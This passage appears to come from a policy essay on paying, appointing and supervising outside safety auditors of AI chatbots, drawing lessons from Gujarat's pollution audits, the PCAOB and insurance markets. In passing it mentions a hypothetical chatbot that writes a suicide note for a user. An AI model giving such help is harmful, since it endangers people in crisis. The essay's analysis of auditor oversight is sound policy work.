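Suppose the auditor makes $100,000 in profit on each yearly audit and expects five more years of work from ExampleChat. If reporting a serious fault would lose it the client, an honest report would cost it $500,000 in profit. If a softened report has a 5% chance of exposure, a purely self-interested auditor would soften the report unless exposure would cost it more than $10 million, which may be more than a small firm has to lose.

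Even if five audit firms are all honest, they may define harmful help differently, and ExampleChat can then pick the one with the narrowest definition. The others get less work, and some of them will notice that their broader definitions are the reason.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the plants hired and paid. The rules barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

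Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
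3. They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the colleges', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes cut that share by about 80%.

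Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research centre behind the project, reports that emissions fell by 28%, mostly at the dirtiest plants. They had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

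Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could offset the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Repeat checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

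Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. Industry can therefore fund its own audits without choosing the auditors, but the reform's effects were measured in the experiment, which used money the researchers had raised.

### What carries over to AI

The flat fee and the central pool would transfer easily. Repeat checks would too, if the company keeps the tested version available, but a second auditor may honestly disagree with the first. A dust reading is right or wrong within a margin of error, while clinicians often disagree about whether a reply was acceptable. A repeat check should therefore treat facts, such as whether an alert arrived, separately from clinical judgements.

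I would leave out the accuracy bonus, at least for judgements. It would reward an auditor for agreeing with the second team, and an auditor who found a fault everyone else had missed would lose money.

Random assignment is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, with about 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Evaluators also specialise, so a random draw could assign SecureBio's experts on biological threats to score conversations about suicide, where their expertise would be of no use.

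AI auditors also have few clients. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few clients.

Personal ties, which Bak-Coleman has criticised, are also a concern. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, where the investigator works, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no funding from the leading developers. The field is so small that a body that excluded everyone with such ties would soon run short of people to appoint.

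A random draw would help even if only two auditors were suitable. If a coin toss decides who audits ExampleChat next year, neither auditor can improve its chances by being lenient this year. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to enlarge the pool of auditors: large accounting firms could hire specialists as subcontractors, academics could train as auditors, and people who had recently left an AI company could do narrow technical tasks on audits led by someone else.

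The comparison with Gujarat is weakest on what happens after an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but few laws punish poor crisis handling by chatbots, so an honest audit of one would have to work mainly through publicity, lawsuits and lost sales.

### Who would appoint, pay and remove the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. It could inspect auditors, fine them, disqualify them, or have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To make capture harder, they would give many of its board seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also propose an accreditation programme, with a basic qualification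 and specialist endorsements. They don't recommend any particular way of paying auditors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. The fees are opt-in, so a company with something to hide could presumably stay out. The memo also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, a concern that also applies to a federal clearinghouse.

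Another plan, published in Tech Policy Press, is inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, even $10 million would buy 16 to 33 basic audits, so the plan would probably run short of auditors before it ran short of money. Assessors would also rotate between companies after a set period, which is difficult with so few of them.

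The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where its AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators on expertise and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The AI Office says its views may still change. The system could make it harder for a developer to hire a weak evaluator, but the developer could still choose among the good ones.

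It also doesn't deal with developers who say they couldn't find an outside assessor. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, proposed that the EU's Code of Practice require outside assessments by default and exempt a developer only after a four-week search had failed.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets standards | Who can remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
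| Current voluntary practice | The company | The company or donors | The parties, with AEF-1 as an option | The company, by not inviting it back |
| Supervisor modelled on the PCAOB | Undecided | Undecided | The supervisor, with government approval | The supervisor |
| Accreditation alone | The company | The company | The accrediting body | The accrediting body |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | Presumably the clearinghouse |
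| Pooled fund | The fund | Companies, through the fund, with some donations | The fund at first, accreditation bodies later | The fund, by not hiring it again |
| EU scoring | The developer | Usually the developer | The AI Office | Nobody directly, though a low score would hurt |

The clearinghouse and the fund are the most similar to the Gujarat reform, because in both, the company neither chooses nor pays its auditor. Either would work better if a supervisor repeated some of the audits.

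Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a competitive market instead. The government would set the safety outcomes, licensed organisations would check whether AI systems meet them, and companies that opted in would gain a trusted signal and some legal clarity. Competition might attract more auditors, and clear outcomes would leave them less room for leniency. But Gujarat's auditors also held licences, competed for clients and measured against fixed limits, and before the reform they falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as within the limit.

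Desai points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under its terms, a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December but have set January dates for their control standards. They will therefore choose auditors before settling what the auditors should check.

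### What supervision fixed after Enron

The PCAOB exists because of an audit failure. In 2000, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. Enron had hidden large debts. When it collapsed in 2001, its employees lost their jobs and much of their pensions, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

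Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate bad audits and fine the auditors. The Act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

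A supervisor can therefore catch an auditor who skips the work. In an AI audit, inspectors could ask for the test logs and find that nobody had run the 80-message conversations described in the report. They would have more trouble catching an auditor who ran every test but settled every doubtful result in the company's favor, because each decision might look reasonable on its own.

Inspectors also have to keep secret which audits they will examine. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff used leaked PCAOB information about upcoming inspections to revise their work on the audits selected.

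Andersen's collapse left only four giant accounting firms, so a supervisor will hesitate to close another. A supervisor of AI auditors would face the same difficulty from the start. If only two organisations could run a proper crisis audit, disqualifying one would leave every company with the same auditor. Fines, or a ban on the individuals responsible, would be more credible threats.

### Whether insurers and buyers demand audits

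Brundage and colleagues think that auditors paid by insurers would have better reasons to be accurate than auditors paid by the company being audited, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer could also make an audit worthwhile for its customer by offering a discount. If a companion app paid $2 million a year for liability cover, a 20% discount for passing a basic audit would save it $400,000, which might cover the cost of the audit.

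For now, insurers seem more interested in avoiding the risk. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally's company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so it would benefit if they covered AI again. Insurers that exclude AI harms have no reason to ask for audits of those risks.

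Allen (2026) proposes four policy changes to build up an AI insurance market in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Brundage and colleagues would start by having governments decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks. They would also have governments require AI companies to hold explicit cover before selling to the state.

They recommend that public bodies go further and require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. There is little sign that any insurer or government buyer now requires an outside safety audit before doing business with a leading AI developer.

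Customers have had more success with information security. Large businesses commonly ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over data. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of auditing as mature and widely adopted. The main US accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer SOC 2 together with technical tests of those agents. Desai notes that the tests are repeated every quarter, much more often than most safety evaluations. These tests don't replace a crisis audit, since an agent can keep data secure and still write a suicide note for a user.

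People in crisis have much less bargaining power than a bank buying software, and many use free accounts. But a school authority can bargain for its students. Its tender could require a crisis audit less than six months old, covering 13- to 17-year-olds, from an auditor the authority had approved. If several authorities used the same wording, a supplier could satisfy them all with one audit.

### Checking the auditor

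Someone reading ExampleChat's report can't appoint a supervisor, but can look for several kinds of evidence that the auditor does honest work.

A repeat test by another body is the strongest check on an auditor. The auditor found 12 cases of harmful help in 300 conversations and passed the other 288. Suppose 12 of those 288 were also harmful and the auditor missed them. If different clinicians rescored a random 60 of the 288, their sample would have about a 94% chance of including at least one missed case. This would check the scoring but not the choice of conversations, so the second body should also write some conversations of its own. Neither the company nor the first auditor should know in advance which conversations the second body will pick.

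Published transcripts, like those from Transluce's crisis study, let anyone attempt part of this check. An auditor that keeps everything confidential might be just as careful, but readers cannot verify that.

Readers can also judge an auditor by how often it has published bad news. If a quarter of products had a serious fault, an auditor that examined 20 random products properly would have only a 0.3% chance of finding no serious faults. A clean record is less suspicious than that figure suggests, because companies with good products are more likely to volunteer for an audit. The number of audits completed without a published report is also useful, since those may include audits that found serious faults. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic count in its favour here.

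Finally, the reader should check what happened to the auditor's recommendations. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, shows on its website whether each recommendation is still open. An AI auditor could similarly mark each of its own as retested, fixed according to the company, rejected or still open. ExampleChat says it has changed how its app handles farewell notes. If next year's report still lists that fault as "fixed according to the company", the reader should ask why nobody has retested it.
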